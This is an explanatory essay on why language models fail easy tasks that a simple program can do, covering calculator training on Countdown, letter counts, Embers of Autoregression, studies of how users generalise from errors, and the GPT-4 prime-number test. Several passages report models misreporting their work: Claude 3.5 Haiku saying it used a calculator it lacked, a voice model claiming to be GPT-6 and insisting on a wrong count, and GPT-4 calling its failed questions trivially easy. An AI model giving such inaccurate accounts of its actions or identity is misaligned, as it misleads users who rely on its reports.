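Developers can also train the model to make better calls. Xu and Wang did this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 25 can reach 46 with 3 × 7 + 25.

They started with written solutions that contained arithmetic mistakes. At each mistake they inserted a calculator call and the correct result, and had a model continue from there. Training on these examples taught the model how to write a call and how to carry on after the result came back. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the final answer and did not separately reward calculator use. On 1,024 new puzzles, the models solved these shares at the first attempt:

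| Training | Without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| Examples, then a better reinforcement learning method | not tested | 66.0% |

The better method, DAPO, generates several answers to each puzzle and discards puzzles whose answers are all right or all wrong, since these give the model nothing to compare. It discarded about 61% of the puzzles in this experiment.

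Xu and Wang compared results with and without a calculator at two stages, and the calculator helped at both. However, reinforcement learning without a calculator helped more than a calculator without reinforcement learning. This makes sense because the hard part of Countdown is finding the right combination, and a calculator only checks combinations the model has already generated.

A program could do the searching too. Four numbers can be arranged in 24 orders, with 64 choices of operations and 5 ways of placing parentheses, which makes at most 7,680 expressions. A Python script can try them all in a moment. The experiment is a good test of whether a model can learn to use a calculator, but anyone who only wanted to solve Countdown puzzles would give the whole search to a program and use the model only to read the question.

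### Which part of the system replied?

In the "seventeen" video of September 2026, GPT-Live-1 had the option of calling a stronger model, not a calculator. It didn't delegate, and insisted that the word has three e's. According to Landymore, the voice eventually said "Alright" and fell silent. When Husk asked whether it now agreed, it said the answer was still three.

Husk had asked GPT-Live-1 the same question two months earlier, on 8 July, the day OpenAI released the model. It answered "two" (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*). Two clips from someone known for exposing voice mode's mistakes can't establish an error rate, but they show that the system was still failing to delegate a question its voice model had publicly got wrong before.

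OpenAI may have good reasons to delegate sparingly, since a pause is more awkward in a spoken conversation than in a written one. But as Husk pointed out, a user's objection is an easily detected and fairly strong sign that the system needs help. If the system had delegated after the first objection, Husk would have had a short wait, and the stronger model could have tried to answer.

Asking a system which of its models replied can't establish the answer, as the voice's claim to be GPT-6 shows. A model can reliably identify itself only if its training or instructions include that information, and either can be wrong or out of date. A model's statement that it used a tool is also weak evidence, since Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator when it had none.

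Code and output that the application itself displays are much better evidence, because they show that a program ran and what it returned. The user should still compare the final answer with the output, in case the model ignored the output. Developers who build directly on a model can check more than users can, because they choose the model by name and can log every tool call, so they can count how often it fails to make one.

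The two sets of identical GPT-5 scores with opposite labels suggest that even researchers can lose track. A user who only needs one dependable count can simply ask for the program and run it. Which model wrote the code then doesn't matter as long as the code is right, and one line of Python is easy to check.

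## Does being built for another purpose excuse the error?

Some people think that sums and letter counts are unfair tests because nobody built language models for such work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers trained the model to predict text, so arithmetic is not its purpose.
2. A test of something outside a system's purpose does not measure how well the system serves that purpose.
3. Therefore a failed sum is no mark against the model.

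The claim that a tool should be judged by tests of what it was built for is hard to dispute. A thermometer that can't tell the time is no worse as a thermometer. The claim that language models were built to predict text, not to do arithmetic, is less certain, because a system's purpose can mean what developers trained it for, what a company sells it for, or what people use it for. Even if both claims are true, they show only that getting a sum wrong doesn't count against the model as a predictor of text.

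Boykis argued in November 2024, after researchers had asked GPT-4o to multiply pairs of numbers, that developers generally train such models for language tasks, particularly completing text and chatting. She said a calculator has addition built in, whereas a model's answer depends on how often text like "2+2" appeared in its training data. That is too simple, since researchers have found arithmetic rules inside these networks, but models and calculators are designed differently. Boykis thinks people test models on mathematics anyway because they have always tried to calculate with the machines they invented, and because they want to know whether models can reason.

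Boykis does not excuse the products, though. Jakob's Law, a rule of thumb in interface design, holds that people expect the same kind of output from the same kind of interface. Someone who types "What's 2 + 2?" into a box expects 4 every time, and Boykis calls the models' inconsistency a "disastrous violation" of this rule. One can consistently think that the tests rest on a misunderstanding of the model and that the product misleads its users.

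### How training shapes the errors

The best evidence that the training purpose affects errors comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each token from the ones before it. They start from the fact that a model looks for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

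P(input | output) × P(output)

The left-hand factor measures how well an output fits the question, and the right-hand factor measures how common that output is as text. Only one answer fits a sum or a letter count, so how common it is shouldn't matter. But a model estimates the fit imperfectly, so several answers remain plausible and the more common ones have an advantage.

Suppose a model has to count 29 letters, and its internal evidence fits 29 twice as well as 30. If 30 is three times as common in text as 29, the combined odds still favour 30 by three to two. These figures are invented, but GPT-4 did count a list of 30 letters correctly and then answer 30 for a list of 29. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave roughly as if they calculated the two factors, not that they literally do so.

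"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a short program can do. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% of the messages right when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" A program that shifts the letters back would decode both kinds perfectly.

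GPT-4 also did much better on common tasks than on rare ones of similar difficulty:

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | Work out (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Decode a shift of 3 letters | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 letters | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters of words | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse order | 32% |

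The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are common on the internet. The other formula has no special use. Each takes one multiplication and one addition, but for an input of 328, GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 for the temperature formula and gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the other. Mentioning Celsius and Fahrenheit in the prompt made GPT-4 more accurate still, although the instructions already gave the formula.

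The inherent difficulty of the rare tasks can't explain why scores were lower for a shift of 2 than for a shift of 3. Sorting provides another check. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending numerical order about equally often. When GPT-4 sorted numbers, its scores for the two directions were also close, at 82% and 80%. The fact that tokens hide a word's letters doesn't explain much here either, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words.

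### Reasoning models and later evidence

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and mostly answered without writing out its reasoning, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. McCoy and colleagues also claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them.

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported results for o1 on several of the same tests. Its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For example, o1 joined the first letters of words correctly 100% of the time and the second letters 99.9% of the time.

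A difference can be hard to see when scores are that close to 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with i. o1 did substantially better at sorting these words alphabetically than in reverse. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the acronym and cipher tasks than on the common ones, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. Training a model to reason had weakened the influence of common text but not removed it.

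Later studies give mixed evidence, though they didn't repeat the original experiments. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested the effect of rarity directly by mixing examples of two tasks into models' training text at controlled frequencies. The tasks were a comparison and modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were rare, but smaller ones did not.

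Sato found something similar for multiplication. The correlation between how often a product appeared in a large collection of web text and whether the model got it right was 0.27 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.04 for the largest. This suggests the largest model relied much less on having seen the particular product before.

Other results suggest that familiarity still matters on less routine problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models did much better on standard probability exercises than on counterintuitive ones, many of which needed only elementary concepts. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that used a memorised rule in a problem where that rule had been changed. In *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decoding problems, models made many errors on names in two of the ciphers. This fits the 2023 findings, since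 names are hard to guess from the rest of a sentence, but the ciphers were also harder than a simple shift.

### Predicting an error is not excusing it

McCoy and colleagues use a model's training to predict where it will fail, which is different from excusing the failure. They compare such failures to human back pain. Our skeleton evolved from that of four-legged animals, and walking upright strains it. That history helps explain why our backs hurt, but a doctor who knows it will still treat the pain.

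They advise caution with language models when a task is rare or the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. Many questions that a simple program could answer meet one of these conditions. For instance, the sum of two random 50-digit numbers is almost certainly a string that nobody has written before.

McCoy and colleagues also say it is still necessary to test whether models do what people want. Knowing how a model was trained helps a tester choose better questions. A test that used only ordinary sentences would have shown GPT-4 at its best on the cipher and missed the drop to 13%. If anything, the mismatch between training and use is a reason to run more tests outside the training purpose rather than dismiss them.

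### What the developers trained it for

A wrong answer in arithmetic is usually a poor prediction of text as well. People who write "127 × 82 =" mostly follow it with 10414, so GPT-5.2's answer of 10314 was a mistake even as text prediction. The training purpose does help explain why training didn't remove the mistake, because arithmetic makes up a small part of the training text and a model can predict text very well overall while getting some of it wrong. The strawberry question is less clear, since so many articles quote the wrong answer.

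Developers also no longer train models only to predict text. Boykis lists two further stages: training the model to follow instructions, then adjusting it to people's rankings of its replies. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to mathematics problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the basis of modern reasoning models. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggested that o1 probably relied on maximising rewards, not only on reducing prediction errors.

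This weakens the argument considerably, because a developer who rewards a model for correct mathematics has made correct mathematics one of its training purposes. McCoy and colleagues accept the general point, although their work on GPT-4 left out the later stages of training on the grounds that text prediction takes up much more of it. After testing o1, they wrote that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of training a system has had. On that view, o1 did better at rare tasks because its developers had trained it to reason, and it still favoured likely answers because they had probably also trained it to predict text.

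### What the company sells it for

Companies advertise their models for work that involves numbers. In launch text that thezvi quotes in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, OpenAI presents GPT-5.2 as suited to professional knowledge work and better at creating spreadsheets. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports a "no tools" score of 100% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students.

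A company that advertises unaided mathematics can't reasonably object when someone tests unaided multiplication, but the test should match the advertised conditions. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers, earned the 100% competition score, so that score doesn't conflict with the errors GPT-5.2 made when it had to answer immediately. Sato also observed that in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking often failed in ChatGPT to recognise that a string of eleven parentheses did not balance. That is more awkward for OpenAI, because the version with the perfect score made the error even though it had room to reason.

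The advertising argument applies only to what a company has claimed. It would be unfair to use OpenAI's claims about spreadsheets against a small free model whose developer offers it for summarising text.

### What people use it for

In 2023, Willison suggested thinking of a language model as a "calculator for words". Anthony Bucci replied, in a passage Willison later quoted, that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses and predictable behaviour, while a chatbot has an "open-ended set of unspecified use cases". According to Rodriguez Louro (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also used the analogy. Her article, *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, objects that a language model doesn't keep to a narrow domain such as mathematics.

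Bucci's point makes it harder to say that a sum falls outside a product's purpose, since one would have to say where that purpose ends. Bender (2024), in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, notes that developers used to build chatbots for a specific range of requests, so users had a fairly clear idea of what a chatbot could do. A chatbot based on a language model will reply to almost anything, so users can't find its limits by seeing which questions it accepts.

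An open-ended purpose doesn't make every question equally important, however. Hardly anyone needs to know how many r's are in "strawberry", as a commenter on Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* suggested, but many people need to calculate interest payments, doses and floor areas. If use determines purpose, failing at sums matters more than failing at letter counts, even though both are equally easy for a program.

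### Answering instead of declining

A calculator that can't display a result shows an error message. In December 2024, the linguist Mark Liberman asked ChatGPT how many times the letter e appears in the first sentence of the US Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT counted word by word and gave a total of 56, but its own counts for the words added up to 55, and the right answer was 50. When Liberman asked again, ChatGPT wrote a program, ran it and got 50.

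Liberman complained on Language Log that the system could have said "I can't count" or written a working program from the start. This is a separate complaint from the one about counting. Even if nobody should expect a text predictor to count letters, a product that can't do it could still decline to answer or say it isn't sure.

A commenter called Yuval replied that the model only completes text and doesn't count, and that nobody deliberately programmed it to count badly. A model needs dedicated training to call a tool at the right time, and Yuval guessed that developers gave letter counting low priority. That is plausible, but it is a poor defence of the product. If a company has decided that a known error isn't worth fixing, the error persists because of the company's priorities, and the model's original training no longer excuses it.

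Asking a model whether a question suits it may not help. McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4 on counting, decoding and swapping words, and after each one asked how hard the question had been on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4 replied 1, the easiest rating, all fifteen times. After one miscount, it explained that counting characters is straightforward for a computer program, though it had not run one. A user who asked GPT-4 how hard a question was could therefore have been falsely reassured, although fifteen questions to a 2023 model can't show how well current models judge their own limits.

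### Is it fair to take away the calculator?

A defender can also argue that a fair test would let the model run a program, as an accountant may use a calculator. Sato concedes that a model with a calculator might have no upper limit on multiplication, but gives several reasons for testing without one.

The most persuasive argument is that arithmetic comes up in the middle of other work. Qwen2.5-72B was right on 98.6% of products of numbers up to 99. If a longer problem needed ten such products, the model would get them all right about 87% of the time, assuming the errors were independent and went uncorrected. One error can also lead to others, because the model continues from its own wrong text. A model might avoid calling a calculator at every step to save calls and space. Sato adds that researchers have seen models become much less certain immediately after a tool returns a result, and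 suggests that such results look unlike most of the text the models learned from.

However, a model may multiply more accurately in the middle of a long solution than it did in Sato's tests. Those tests mostly measured immediate answers, but a model reasoning in writing can break a product into easier parts.

Sato also imagines an AI that runs a nuclear reactor, misjudges whether the status flag 11000 contains an odd number of 1s, and opens a door. Any sensible designer would have an ordinary program check the flag. The example is a good argument against relying on a model alone, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model must be able to check the flag itself.

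Bie and colleagues accept that tools or targeted training could probably fix addition, but they doubt that developers can make general-purpose systems reliable by correcting weaknesses one at a time. Addition errors are unusually easy to find and measure, and models have other weaknesses that nobody can fully anticipate.

The worry that a tool fixes only one weakness seems overstated for questions a simple program can answer, because the same code interpreter can add, count letters and sort lists. Using it well also takes skill, but that skill is more general than adding 50-digit numbers. The worry is stronger for questions that no short program can answer, such as whether to walk to the car wash.

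This argument also depends on wanting one system to do everything, as Bie and colleagues acknowledge. Liberman instead expected developers to build many systems, each for a particular problem. Finding and fixing errors one at a time is ordinary engineering for a system with a narrow job.

Tests with and without tools are therefore both fair if the tester says which kind was run. A developer who plans to run the model without tools needs the score without them, while a user of a chat product needs the score of the whole system.

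### Where the argument holds

The argument from purpose works when somebody has given the system a specific job that doesn't include the failed task. If a publisher uses a model only to suggest book titles, the model's inability to multiply 127 by 82 doesn't matter for that job. The same is true of a model in a system that sends all arithmetic to a calculator, although a tester should still check that the model passes on the right numbers.

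Being built for another purpose doesn't excuse a general chat product that answers a sum incorrectly and without warning, though how the model learned may explain the error. The company trained the model partly on mathematics, advertised it for work with numbers, and let it answer sums.

For such products, the argument works better as advice than as an excuse. Bie and colleagues suggest that language models may be the wrong tools when finding a single correct answer matters. Boykis reached a similar view in 2024 and avoided using them to count r's or for anything that couldn't be checked. This advice is cautious now that many systems can run code, but it is still sensible for a model without tools. However, it only protects people who have heard it, and new users have no reason to look for it when a chat window answers every sum they enter.

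## What does one wrong easy answer show about harder tasks?

A language model's skills don't build on one another the way a person's do. If ChatGPT miscounts the r's in "strawberry", that is therefore a much weaker reason to distrust it with a contract or a proof than the same mistake by a person would be. But a wrong easy answer is still fair evidence about harder questions of the same kind, and about longer tasks that include the easy question as a step.

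### Why the inference works for people

Children learn to count before they learn to add, and to add before they learn algebra. An adult who can't count the letters in a word is therefore very unlikely to be able to write a proof.

One easy mistake can be much stronger evidence about a person's ability than about a model's, because its strength depends on how much more often weak candidates make it than strong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 people who can write proofs would miscount the r's, and one in 20 of those who can't. The mistake is then 50 times as likely from someone who can't write proofs, so an observer who began at 50% should end up about 98% sure that this person can't. Now suppose that 40% of the models that can write proofs miscount, and 60% of those that can't. The same mistake should raise the observer's confidence that a model can't write proofs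 only from 50% to 60%.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that we judge AI as we would judge a person. People assume that whatever is hard for them is hard for the AI too, so they take a failure on an easy task as a strong sign of low ability. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and tested it on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for people, and its success on a problem was not significantly related to how many people failed it. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though their expectations fell with difficulty only about half as steeply as they did for a human test-taker.

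### The proofs of 2026

Mathematical results from 2026 suggest that a system doesn't have to master counting before it can help solve much harder problems. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that, earlier in the year, an internal OpenAI model settled another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations that describe how fluids move.

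These results show that the developers' methods can produce research mathematics without first producing a reliable letter counter, since the same companies had kept releasing models that got easy questions wrong. They don't show one network proving theorems and miscounting letters in the same week, because OpenAI's internal model was a different system from the ChatGPT product that found one r in "cranberry".

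The Riemann proof is also a special case because it can be checked without trusting Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof. A miscounted word is no reason to doubt a proof that has passed such a check. No program can check a legal summary in the same way, so the reliability of the model that wrote it matters much more.

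### How people generalise from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured what people conclude from a single answer. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The change in the estimate is the effect of seeing that answer.

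The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from mathematics and law to keeping track of shuffled objects. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's estimates and used more of those.

So people are more discriminating than the sweeping version of the strawberry argument suggests, but they react more to failure than to success. A statistical model trained on the judgements estimated an average 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One participant explained that they changed their mind because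 the language model "had a problem with an easy question".

People also reason from hard to easy, and this can go wrong too. After seeing that Llama-2 70B, a Meta model, had worked out an economic quantity correctly, participants became more confident that it would manage this:

((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The answer is −3, and a line of Python finds it, but the model got it wrong.

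In a smaller test with 585 pairs of questions on chemistry and logic, people's predictions about other people were more accurate than their predictions about language models. This is consistent with their using a rule they had learned from people, but two subject areas are too few to settle it.

### A better model that people use worse

Vafa and colleagues then asked what such beliefs do to a model's performance in use. If a tester fixes the questions in advance, the model's score is

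Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's answer to question x, t is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(x) is the share of the test that consists of question x. The sum is simply the fraction of right answers. When users decide what to ask, the score becomes

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

The only change is that h(x | f), the share of questions that users choose to give the model, depends on the model itself. A model can therefore score lower if it leads people to misjudge what it can do.

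Their example has two models. Both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. If the three subjects are equally common, the scores are as follows:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test on all three subjects | 33% | 67% |
| What the user decides to ask | Arithmetic only | All three subjects |
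| Score on the questions the user asks | 100% | 67% |

The second model correctly answers every question the first one does, but it scores lower in use because its user reasonably assumed that a model that could do harder calculus could also do easier calculus.

Whether that user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. The second model still answers twice as many questions correctly, so it is the better choice if mistakes are harmless, but it may not be if each mistake could hurt a patient.

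Vafa and colleagues scored eight models for users with different levels of caution. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a user who demands 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, while the small and much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. They conclude that a more capable model can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because its right answers make people overconfident about its other answers.

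The mechanism is plausible, but the measured effect is tiny. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and roughly equals the chance people give that the model will get them wrong. The scores imply that people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions that the models actually get wrong, with GPT-4 only one or two points higher. These beliefs also came from the statistical model, applied to 500 sampled pairs, so this part of the study didn't observe anyone using GPT-4. The arithmetic and calculus example supports the general point better than GPT-4's last place does.

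### Do easy errors put people off?

Dreyfuss and Raux found that odd mistakes make people less likely to use a chatbot. They showed parents real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers they showed were useless, but some were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more understandable error than a discussion of baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers overall were highly useful, so some parents turned down a good source of advice because its errors looked stupid.

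Another experiment found little sign that errors on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

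The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anthis and colleagues gave participants a summary of the tool's errors, including its error rate, before they bid on more tasks of the same kind. Someone who knows that a tool fails three times in ten has less need to guess its general ability. The parents saw a few odd replies and no error rate, so they were more like someone looking at a strawberry screenshot. The diagram study was also too small to reliably detect a difference of a cent or two, and its participants did lower their general expectations of AI slightly more after easy errors.

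Projection can also make people trust AI too much. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign two sets of mathematics problems to either an AI or a person. People did better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI did far better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best choice was to give the easy set to a person and the hard set to the AI. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants still gave both sets to the AI when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. These participants may have assumed that an AI that can do the hard problems can also do the easy ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

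### Easy questions are not a safe zone

That assumption would do little harm if models never failed on easy questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested 32 models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project to see whether there was a level of difficulty at which they never failed. It covered five types of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and transforming text, for example by extracting the domain from an email address. The researchers rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, using people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it.

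Within each type of task, models were less accurate on the questions that people expected to find harder. This differs from what Dreyfuss and Raux found for GPT-3.5, probably because sums of one to 100 digits cover a much wider range of difficulty than school mathematics problems do. The pattern gives some basis for inferring from a wrong easy answer that a model will struggle with harder questions of the same type. For example, a model that fails on short anagrams will probably do worse on long ones.

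Accuracy on the easiest questions was often far from perfect. None of the Meta models reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level of any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one real exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues use addition to show why this matters. Early models failed at 20 + 183, so nobody used them to add. Later models can add 50-digit numbers, so a user who knows this will not expect them to get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, and may well miss the error when they do. In a separate test, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. The only questions on which both the models and the checkers made few errors were easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams.

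The study also found that wrong answers had largely replaced abstention. The earliest models often gave no usable answer, while models trained to follow instructions nearly always gave one, and it was often plausible but wrong. Zhou and colleagues see this as a loss of reliability, which is only partly fair. They counted any reply that wasn't an answer as abstention, but many of the early models' replies were just irrelevant text, which isn't evidence of caution. Still, users can see at once that irrelevant text doesn't answer their question, whereas a wrong city or sum looks just like a right one.

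### Do newer models have a safe zone?

The models in the *Nature* study date from 2020 to 2023, and none used tools or extended written reasoning. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published examples from models that came out too late for the study. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", then turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Here the same model solved a hard anagram and failed an easy one. But the team picked these examples to make the point, so they don't show how often this happens.

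Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) give more systematic evidence in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They generated tedious but easy questions and gradually made them longer. When asked to count one letter in a short paragraph, o1 solved every problem within five attempts, while the other six models solved between 5% and 30%. So written reasoning could fix letter counting, but it didn't for every reasoning model, since DeepSeek's R1 was at the bottom of that range.

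Even o1 became unreliable once the questions were long enough. One task was to find which of four sets of true and false values makes a logical formula true, which a short program can do by trying each set. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. o1 was always right on formulas nested up to four levels deep, but it was right 73% of the time at eight levels and 35% at twelve. Malek and colleagues suggest that models make small mistakes at individual steps, and that more steps lead to more mistakes.

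The models of 2026 have moved this boundary, but it still exists. They are much better at unaided multiplication, for example, but GPT-5.4 still made frequent errors on Ni's elementary number questions. Malek and colleagues recommend judging a model by the simplest problem it struggles with as well as by the hardest one it can solve. Sato's zero-error horizon is a way to measure the first of these. The advice remains sound for current models, because the hardest problems they can solve are now so advanced that users can no longer infer much from them about performance on easy ones.

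### What carries over to harder work

A wrong answer to an easy question is evidence about a harder task mainly when the harder task includes the easy one. Most proofs don't involve counting letters, and the main causes of letter-counting errors, such as models receiving text as tokens rather than letters, don't affect an argument about prime numbers. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is therefore very weak evidence about how well a model writes proofs.

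Arithmetic is different because, as Sato argues, it is often a step in other work. Malek and colleagues also tested long word problems in which people give each other apples, eat some or swap what they have. Each statement is simple, but the solver has to keep track of every total. On the longest problems, o1 found the right answer within five attempts only 55% of the time. In one failure they examined, the cause was an error in a single step.

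Suppose a model drafts a contract clause that gives 90 days' notice from 14 March and states the end date. The right date is 12 June, which a program can find in one line. A lawyer reviewing the draft will probably study the liability clause and skip the date, because the date is easy to work out. That is a sensible way to review a human's draft, but a model with no calendar tool may be more likely to get the date wrong than the liability clause.

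A model's failure on an easy question doesn't prove that the model is useless, and it is a poor reason to reject the model's harder work. The failure still matters, because it is a good reason not to assume that the easy parts of that work are correct.

### When the model has seen the question before

A right answer to a famous question proves little either, because the model may have memorised it. ChatGPT's success with "strawberry" and failure with "cranberry" suggested this, and Malek and colleagues tested the idea on 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third. Can they all end up the same colour?

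They can't. For only one colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so their numbers must be equal. But each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours unchanged or changes it by 3, and the differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4. None of these is a multiple of 3, so no two colours can ever have equal numbers.

Malek and colleagues then changed the 13 in the puzzle to 15. This makes the puzzle trivial, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. On this version, o1 still worked through an argument like the one for the original. It reached the right answer but didn't use the obvious method.

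Models often did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. To check whether the familiar wording was to blame, the researchers also told 64 of the trivial puzzles as different stories, with football fans in place of chameleons. These are the percentages of right answers on those 64:

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version as a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
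| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All the models did better when the trivial puzzle no longer resembled the famous one, which is good evidence that they were partly recalling the original's solution. But o1 still missed 41% of the trivial puzzles in their new form, so memory explains only some of the errors. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model on the trivial versions, barely improved with the new form, but on the full set of 97 puzzles it scored 87.6% on the originals and only 74.2% on the trivial versions.

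*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar pattern with 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions that required the same type of reasoning but had different details and solutions. Models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

Memorised answers can also make a model look weaker than it is. GPT-4o got 33% of the trivial puzzles right in their familiar wording and 52% when they were told as new stories, so it failed some puzzles it could solve because it mistook them for famous ones. The same could happen with "strawberry", because many articles about the question repeat the wrong answer, two. A model trained on them may give that answer without counting, and so fail on "strawberry" but get a less famous word right.

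## Which well-known tests misjudged the models, and how?

Two of the most widely reported tests of language models used questions that a short program can answer. In 2023, a study seemed to show that over three months GPT-4 had almost lost the ability to recognise prime numbers. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses once puzzles get long enough. Both teams found real effects, but people drew broader conclusions than the measurements supported.

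### The prime-number test

A prime number is divisible only by 1 and itself. To check whether 17077 is prime, a program can divide it by every whole number up to its square root, which is about 130.7, and see whether there is always a remainder:

```python
all(17077 % d for d in range(2, 131))   # True, so 17077 is prime
```

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 500 questions of this kind to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The prompt asked the models to think step by step. These were the shares of right answers:

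| Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 86.8% |

Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and the study seemed to prove them right. According to the headline of a Fortune story (Confino, 2023), ChatGPT fell from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem". Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called the drop "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

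But all 500 numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed this out in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* A model's score on a yes-or-no test like this one is

accuracy = s × (accuracy on primes) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on composites)

where s is the share of primes in the test, and composites are numbers that are not prime. When s is 1, the score doesn't depend at all on what the model does with composites. A program that ignores the number and always gives the same answer would score as follows:

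| Fixed answer | Primes only | Half primes, half composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% |

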